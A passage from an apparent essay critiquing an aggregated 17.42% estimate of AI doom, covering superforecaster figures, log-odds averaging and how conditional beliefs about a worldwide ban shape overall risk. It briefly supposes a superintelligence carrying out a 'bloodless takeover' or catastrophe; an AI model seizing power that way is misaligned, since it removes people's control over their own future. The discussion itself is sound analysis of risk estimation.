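But the superforecasters estimated the chance of mass death, while the author's idea of doom can also include outcomes that leave people alive but make their lives permanently much worse. A superforecaster who expected a bloodless takeover could therefore give the same 0.88%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The author says a logarithmic average would have been just as defensible as this one, and applying the same weights to the logarithms of the odds gives about 5%. The reasoning is far too imprecise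 to justify the two decimal places in 17.42%.

An overall figure can also hide what people expect others to do. Harms objects that Bentham's Bulldog counts a possible worldwide ban as a reason for optimism, when MIRI is arguing that people must act to bring one about. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to cause a catastrophe if built, but only 20% likely to be built, because they expect a ban. Another thinks it is 90% likely to be built, but only 20% likely to cause a catastrophe if it is. Both would put the risk at 18%, but if the ban failed, the first would put it at 90%.
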